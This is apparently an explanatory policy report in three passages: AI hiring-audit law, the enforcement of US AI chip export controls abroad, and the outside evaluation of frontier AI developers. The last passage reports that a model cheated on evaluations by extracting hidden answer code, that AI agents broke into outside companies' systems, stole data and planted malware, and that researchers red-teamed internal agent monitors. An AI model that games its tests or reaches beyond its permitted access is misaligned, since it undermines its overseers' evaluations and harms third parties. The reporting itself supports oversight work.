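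Illinois and Connecticut have responded to similar problems without copying the audits. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation in Illinois if the effect is discriminatory. A discriminatory result can therefore itself be illegal there, whereas Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices to applicants and employees. It covers tools whose output is "a substantial factor" in a decision, so employers may find it harder to avoid the law by giving another factor more weight than the tool. But neither state requires employers to calculate impact ratios, so an employer might discriminate without anyone measuring it.

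The strongest defence of New York's employers is still that those without a posted audit may not be breaking the law. Of the 391 employers in the students' sample, 18 had posted audits. Anywhere from none to all of the other 373 were in violation, depending on how many used tools the law covers. Neither the study nor the department's low complaint count narrows that range.

The department could check a random sample to estimate how many of the 373 employers without posted audits need one. It could pick 60 and ask each which tools it uses, how it weighs their output and why it thinks the law does not apply. When an answer looked doubtful, it could ask for records and a demonstration. If none of the 60 turned out to need an audit, the department could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 373, or roughly 19 employers, did. Sampling would take far fewer staff than checking every employer,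 but in its reply to the Comptroller the department declined to set up this kind of search beyond complaints.

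## American AI chips abroad and the partners who check where they go

The United States tries to control AI chips after they have left the country, when they may be in a warehouse that American police have no power to search. Exporting the most powerful of these chips, mostly Nvidia's, to China requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS inspects some shipments itself, but for the rest it relies on server makers, distributors, data centre operators and foreign governments to notice when chips have been diverted. In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged that people linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown dummy servers to the company's own auditors and had also prepared dummy servers for a BIS inspection.

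### How the controls follow a chip

American export law now reaches much further abroad than it did at the time of the Toshiba sale. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or software. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, and anyone supplying them with controlled goods needs a licence.

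This legal reach does not tell BIS where a chip is. A sale of AI servers can go through several checks:

1. The buyer tells the server maker who will use the servers and where, and promises not to send them on to a forbidden destination.
2. The server maker's compliance staff review the papers. They may also visit the data centre, sometimes with staff from Nvidia.
3. If the sale needs a licence, BIS may investigate the buyer first, and it can attach conditions to the licence.
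4. After delivery, BIS may send someone to see whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be.

A dishonest buyer can avoid the third check. The licence requirement in the Super Micro case applied to transfers to China and Hong Kong, so a company could avoid a licence review by claiming to keep the servers in Southeast Asia. Toshiba Machine similarly kept its application away from CoCom by misdescribing its milling machines.

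BIS pays none of the outsiders it relies on, and each has something to lose by being strict.

| Delegate | What it can check | What strictness may cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | The buyer's papers and premises | A sale |
| Distributor | Its own customers' orders | A sale |
| Data centre operator | Which servers are in its building | A tenant |
| Host government | Customs records, and premises if its law allows | Trade, investment and good relations with China |

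The seller's check can be weak even inside the United States. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports on Alan Hao Hsu, whose Texas company had been inactive for about ten years and operated from a vacant office suite. Starting in October 2024, it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China through Singapore and Malaysia. No foreign government could have checked this buyer, because both companies were American.

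### What BIS checks itself

An *end-use check* is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as stated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, and the other 1,786 were *post-shipment verifications*, checks on goods already delivered. Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the total.

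These checks covered everything BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only some concerned AI chips. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications, or 17 for each post-shipment verification. This ratio probably overstates BIS's coverage, because one licence can cover several shipments and many exports need no licence.

BIS says it is greatly increasing its enforcement staff in 2026. More officers would allow more checks, but the Super Micro case suggests that BIS also needs to change how it does them.

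### The Super Micro allegations

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of a server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name the company, but the Bureau of Industry and Security identifies it as Super Micro.

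Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was based in Thailand. Super Micro shipped the servers to the buyer through Taiwan. The buyer allegedly had them repackaged and sent to China, while Super Micro's compliance staff received false documents indicating that the buyer was keeping them.

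The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* describes all of them as servers the defendants allegedly conspired to divert. The only figure in the prosecutors' summary for servers that reached China covers a few weeks. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went there without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025.

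Super Micro audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants prepared for such inspections by filling the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, and later set up some of them for a BIS inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the BIS inspection to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's audit gave false assurance because the defendants deceived the auditors, and they then tried to defeat BIS's back-check.

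Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The case against Liaw and Chang remains unproven. Chang is a fugitive, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

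Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stresses that the company is not a defendant. The company has cut ties with all three defendants. The indictment alleges that they deceived Supermicro's compliance staff.

### Why the audits could miss the missing servers

Strict compliance staff can cost a server maker a very large order, which weakens its incentive to enforce the rules. In this case the conflict allegedly existed inside the company as well. Liaw ran business development, and the compliance staff were supposed to stop sales he was trying to make. Japan's trade ministry had a similar conflict of interest in the Toshiba case.

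But the compliance staff did visit, so a lack of incentive may not be the whole explanation. An auditor who counts boxes and reads labels can't tell a working server from a good replica. If half the servers in a warehouse were fake, an auditor who switched on ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one fake. If only a tenth were fake, the chance would be 65%, and the auditor would need to test about 30 servers to raise it above 95%.

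Such tests take time, electricity and someone who knows what a working server should do. BIS could provide more of all three without making more visits. A visit that only confirms the number of boxes takes few resources and still adds to the yearly total of checks, so the total is a poor measure of how many diversions BIS would detect.

Audits can also come too late. The $510 million of servers had allegedly left about three months before Super Micro's audit. A perfect audit in August would have exposed the buyer and stopped further orders, but it could not have brought the servers back. The same limit applies to the 97% of BIS's own checks that take place after shipment.

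### How Taiwan's customs officers stopped a shipment

A second Super Micro case tested the checks made by the companies and a host government. 聯合新聞網's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, a Taiwanese news report from the court, describes the prosecution of eight people, including managers at the Taiwan offices of Nvidia and Super Micro, accused of reselling AI servers to China. The buyer had declared that it would install 130 servers in a Taiwanese data centre and not send them to anyone under American sanctions.

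Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to the data centre on 10 September 2025. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager knew the buyer had a price quotation but no lease, and that its space was too small for the servers. He allegedly let Nvidia's inspectors believe all was in order and pressed the company to approve the sale before the review was finished. Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that its employees knew about any diversion. A manager at the data centre company has denied wrongdoing, comparing his firm to a landlord.

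According to the prosecutors, 74 of the servers then went to China, 50 of them through Indonesia. When the group tried to export the last 56 to Japan, customs officers demanded a permit for strategic high-technology goods. The permit application contained false information, which exposed the scheme.

The companies' inspection allegedly failed even though it took place before delivery, while a government permit requirement stopped 43% of the servers. The customs officers only had to insist on the permit, which Taiwanese law required, without finding a hidden warehouse or knowing who the final buyer was. But the requirement didn't stop the earlier shipments, so it works only when customs officers recognise the goods and ask for the permit.

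### Legal power and willingness

Many governments would have found it harder to demand such a document. The CSIS study examines the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and finds that they generally have no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Any powers they have to restrict particular customers are narrower than those the United States has under its Entity List.

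Allies' export controls mostly follow agreements on weapons and military technology, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, which include Russia, must agree unanimously to add an item to its control list. An addition can take up to three years, and the arrangement's founding document rules out measures aimed at a particular country. An ally that waits for Wassenaar before controlling AI chip exports to China will probably never act.

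However, CSIS found that allies can usually add goods to their own national lists. The Netherlands and Japan did this in 2023 for equipment used to make advanced chips, under existing laws, including a Japanese law from 1949. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority can't fully explain why allies' controls are weaker, and that enforcement capacity and willingness matter too.

An ally willing to impose export controls can still act too slowly. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced plans to control exports of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan's controls started in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

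Those countries were controlling their own companies' products, whereas the American government wants Singapore and Malaysia to control American products that pass through their ports or run in their data centres. Singapore and Malaysia bear the cost of enforcement, while much of the security benefit goes to the United States.

### Singapore

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", which include the American controls on AI chips. But Singapore does not condone companies that use fraud there to evade such controls, and it will prosecute them if they break its own laws.

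Under this policy, the buyer commits the offence by lying. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* that prosecutors later added fraud and money laundering charges against four people and brought new charges against four companies.

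The police can use fraud law to question people and hold their passports, but it depends on evidence of a lie. If a buyer openly told a willing seller that the servers were going to China, the sale could break American law without deceiving anyone in Singapore. The two governments can also have trouble proving what a buyer said when the goods, documents and people are in different countries.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, shows these difficulties. The companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with its former chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in the company through this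 check, although its own police had by then been investigating the company for four months.

The police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded they did not have enough evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations, and she left the country. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

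The American inspectors at BIS knew which company they wanted to visit, but only Singapore could keep a witness in the country. The inspectors and the Singaporean police would probably have achieved more if they had shared information earlier.

Singapore has asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with its inquiries into Super Micro since September 2025, but says it has received little, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Singapore also says Super Micro has given only limited cooperation. Super Micro says it has answered every Singaporean request, and denies that Megaspeed was ever its customer.

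Singapore says it is asking the United States for evidence and not getting it, whereas in the Toshiba case the United States offered its evidence and Japan rejected it. If Singapore is right, part of its capacity failure comes from the United States, the delegating authority. American investigators may have good reasons to withhold evidence, since sharing it could harm their own prosecution. But foreign police need an American supplier's records to prove that someone made a false declaration to it. In November 2026 the American and Singaporean governments agreed to keep lines of communication open on these investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

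Singapore benefits from being strict about smuggling because its economy depends on its reputation as an honest place to trade, and because the United States could make it harder for a country known for smuggling to buy chips. But formally enforcing American controls could lead China to retaliate. CSIS reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that Dutch cooperation with American controls would have consequences. Punishing fraud is a compromise that lets Singapore protect its reputation without joining the American policy against China.

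### Malaysia

Malaysia has more direct legal power over chips leaving the country. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that companies needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. A Malaysian customs officer can therefore stop a shipment that has no permit, as the Taiwanese officers did, without first proving that anyone lied to the seller.

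The permit rule helps only with shipments that someone declares or that customs officers discover. A smuggler who hides the contents of a box from American investigators will not apply for a Malaysian permit. To enforce the rule well, Malaysia would need officers who can recognise AI servers and compare exports with the stock that data centre operators say they hold.

Malaysia also has mixed incentives. Its growing data centre industry needs American chips, so the government has a reason to reassure the United States that chips stay where buyers install them. But customers may choose another country if inspections are slow or intrusive. Malaysia would also have to pay for the inspections, and uncovering smuggling might mainly bring it embarrassing publicity.

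A permit rule is therefore better evidence of legal power than of enforcement. To judge whether Malaysia is doing the job the United States wants, it would be more useful to know how many permits Malaysia refuses and how often its officers inspect shipments and data centres.

### Asking the chip where it is

One way to depend less on other governments is to have chips report their own location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification in advanced chips before export. It also proposed requiring licensed exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location.

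Location verification could work by timing a signal. A trusted computer at a known site sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the computer.

Suppose a computer in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 1,200 kilometres through fibre, there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A reply from a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

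This test would help against the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case, because a replica lacks the secret key needed to pass. BIS could also repeat the test at little cost, checking thousands of chips each week without asking a server maker to visit a warehouse or a foreign government to open one.

But the test can only prove that a chip is nearby. A slow reply could come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia, and a chip that does not answer might be stolen, broken or switched off. Someone would still have to visit the site to find out, so the test would work best for choosing which sites to inspect.

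The test also can't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a Malaysian data centre without moving any servers. BIS could learn this only from the operator's customer records, so it would still rely on the operator to keep and report them honestly. Chips sold before a new law took effect would lack the feature unless their makers could add it through software.

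If BIS let Nvidia run the test and received only a yearly summary, it would again depend on a company that profits from selling the chips. BIS could avoid this by sending some of the messages itself.

### More inspectors or fewer sites

BIS could also hire more inspectors. If it sent 40 more officers abroad and each made, say, 100 checks a year, the yearly total would rise from 1,840 to 5,840. An officer who switched on servers and compared them with sales records would make fewer visits.

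American inspectors have a clearer interest in finding diverted chips than a server maker does, and no buyer pays them. But they work in other countries, where they need access to private premises and cannot arrest anyone, so the host government must act on what they find. More inspectors would therefore reduce BIS's dependence on partners for information, but not for police powers.

Another option is to send most chips to a small number of approved data centre operators. They would accept security conditions and regular inspections in return for easier access to chips. Visiting 100 approved sites every month would take BIS 1,200 checks a year, about two-thirds of the number of post-shipment verifications it does now. An approved operator would also have more to lose from one diverted shipment than a small company that could close and reopen under another name.

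The United States takes a similar approach with whole countries in its partnership agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS says the agreements let both countries invest in advanced American chips "under strong security conditions". Large national projects are easier to find than scattered warehouses, but they give the partner bargaining power. If a Gulf state had spent billions of dollars on American chips, the US government might hesitate to punish it over a few missing servers.

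Approval can also lead regulators to stop checking. In September 2025 BIS revoked the authorisations of some approved users in China. Under the earlier arrangement, Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories there received chipmaking equipment without individual licences, which BIS's annual report calls a "loophole". A programme for data centres would need inspections that continue after approval, and a realistic threat to remove operators who fail them.

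### When the United States sells to China itself

Critics say the United States is weakening its partners' reasons to enforce the controls by relaxing its own rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. Hsu smuggled H200s, among other chips, and the H200 also appears in the Super Micro indictment. Malaysian officials might reasonably see little reason to offend China by blocking shipments of a chip that the United States is willing to sell there.

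American prosecutors face a similar question. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, says in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that the government is "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Liz Cannon, who supervised such cases, suggested that a licensing officer could testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. That testimony may satisfy a jury, which has to decide whether the defendants broke the law as it stood, but it is less likely to persuade a foreign government deciding how many customs officers to assign next year.

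CoCom's history offers some support for the objection, because its discipline weakened while members, including the United States, were seeking many exceptions. Recent events in Asia don't show the same pattern, since Singapore brought its additional charges in mid-2026 and Taiwan charged its eight defendants in August, both after Trump's announcement. But this is only weak evidence against the objection, because both governments were prosecuting deception under their own laws and might have done so whatever the United States sold to China.

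The administration replies that its enforcement is stronger than before. BIS reports penalties of about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and a rise in indictments from 112 to 162. It also says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

These figures show that BIS is punishing companies more heavily, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone is checking where chips go. A settlement with Cadence Design Systems over chip design tools accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. BIS also lists its restriction of Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, although Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had promised to license H20 sales to China again.

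A better defence of the policy is that licensed sales are easier to watch than smuggled ones. When BIS licenses a sale, it knows the buyer and the number of chips, and it can impose conditions. Legal sales may also reduce what Chinese buyers will pay smugglers. But this defence depends on whether BIS can check the conditions inside China, where it has even less power than in Singapore or Malaysia and the government has little reason to help.

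## Outside evaluators and auditors of frontier AI developers

The US government leaves the testing of AI models largely to the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let outside evaluators test some of their models, but the developer decides which evaluators get access, what they see and often which confidential facts they may publish.

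In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Common Dreams quotes two experts as saying that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as the experts knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. In Europe, the AI Office can demand access to a model, but it has few staff to do so. American evaluators often have the skill and the will to check models, but they have no authority to demand access.

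### Who the evaluators are

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the outside groups it had worked with on testing:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions
- Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular
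- the British and American governments' AI safety institutes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, says outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods, or add expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation can include repeating a test (a back-check), though models vary between runs and an exact repeat is rarely possible. The forum says developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but in practice the developer chooses both the timing and the depth.

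Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The government institutes run on public money, and contractors such as Irregular sell their services.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has examined OpenAI's systems, writes that his organisation mostly avoids this problem because it depends little on official relationships with developers. An evaluator whose work consists of testing unreleased models cannot avoid that dependence.

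### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

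The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
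| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check relied to some extent on the company's own results.

METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. But if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to hide it. METR wrote that nobody can determine whether they have through a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

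OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says it understood that the teams were checking for confidential information, and that it did not change any of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out methods before anyone sets up formal oversight.

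### What evaluators may publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes another contract with similar terms, which bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. According to its sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as of 5 October 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

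Developers have reason to keep some information secret, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the same information may show why a model is dangerous. When a report leaves it out, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Shlegeris calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as a criticism. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. Readers of the public version could not check everything METR had seen.

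An evaluator also has to decide how to rate a company that shares nothing. If the evaluator gives its best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying silent. If the evaluator assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the rating as uninformed. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some staff at Google's AI laboratory then found the ratings less credible.

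One compromise is to let developers decide which confidential facts an evaluator can publish, but not what it concludes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint risk report in early 2026. According to METR, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

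In July, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation requires. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They also need complete transcripts or copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Six days would not be enough for all of this, although METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can establish basic facts sooner.

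The investigators praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. The pressure came from their need for future access, since nobody had paid them for a favourable report.

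Ordinary tests before release can be rushed too. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic published this, so readers could see that Apollo had made no formal assessment.

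Evaluators who spend more time inside a company do find problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

### The incidents involving Irregular

Outside testing can also create risks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in cybersecurity tests involving Irregular. According to the office of US Representative Lieu, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. A third-party vendor had given them internet access that they should not have had. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes this as an accident by a contractor.

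A test like this is safe only if someone isolates the environment and someone notices when the isolation fails. The contractor controlled the environment's connection to the internet. Anthropic supplied the models and had records of what they did. Freedman and Hadfield don't say which of the two was supposed to monitor the tests as they ran, but nobody detected the break-ins at the time. Anthropic discovered them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records.

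As with the purchase records at PIP, the evidence was there for anyone who looked. Anthropic had the skill to find the break-ins, since its own staff eventually found them. Each company could also save effort by leaving the monitoring to the other. But both may have believed that the environment was sealed and so seen little reason to look.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR began investigating Anthropic's incidents after the disclosure. An investigation can explain the failure, but it won't determine who must monitor the next test. A contract could do that by making the contractor responsible for isolation and requiring the developer to review the records within a day as a check on the contractor.

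Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or forced their disclosure. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since in OpenAI's case Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. But a victim's security team is an unreliable safeguard, because it may miss an attack or not know where it came from.

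Public evaluators have had similar trouble. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Moving tests from a contractor to a government body would not make them safe unless that body monitored the tests closely.

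### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These *embedded evaluators* could observe training and question staff, which would address METR's complaint about tests that begin only when a model is nearly ready for release.

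Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty is in a similar position to a classification society that surveys an important client's ships. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

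METR has since received employee-level access at Anthropic for six researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would have to read as many internal documents as employees do while also designing their own tests. He still preferred the arrangement to having none. Six people could cover one important question thoroughly, provided nobody presented the result as a judgement on the whole company.

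OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Narrower than METR had proposed |
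| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a contract can protect an evaluator's findings while keeping some information confidential. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

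These are useful projects with capable evaluators, but they don't amount to the access Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether training could suppress evidence of worse behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the work it agreed with METR covers less than that proposal. It describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027.

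Employees may also be reluctant to help. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees who have read about the dismissals may say less to evaluators, and these conversations are much of what makes it valuable for evaluators to be inside the company.

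### Rules that need auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work, and questions of funding and access remain open.

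Several legislative proposals rely on *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a government licenses to judge developers against safety goals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes the main proposals, under which the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier.

| Rule | Who may audit | What follows from the audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
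| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | No legal consequence | Signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | A licensed verifier | A report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | One of up to five bodies that the state may approve | Certification helps the company in court | Pilot enacted spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | A private body that the attorney general accredits | A shield from some lawsuits | Reports conflict |

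Weil wrote in July that SB 813 had failed in that session, but Gizmodo reported a signing in September. If the later report is right, the final terms may differ from those Weil described. A developer that can be sued has a reason to reduce every risk it could be blamed for, but the shield would leave it mainly with a reason to do whatever keeps the shield.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enrol with the state. Developers can use a register to see whom they may hire, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities.

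Apollo's project at OpenAI took six people four months, or 24 person-months, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. Repeating it every year at five developers would take 120 person-months a year, or ten full-time specialists. If audits covered four kinds of risk and each took as much effort, they would need 40 specialists. That is a small number for an industry this rich, but few people have the skills, and the developers are hiring them too. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make scarce specialists harder to share.

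Evaluators face a scientific problem that more auditors would not solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less certain as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. If a law requires a yearly certificate before anyone knows how to test for the danger, even honest auditors may give false assurance.

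### Private auditors under public supervision

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a market of private auditors under a public supervisor. It defines four levels of assurance, from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

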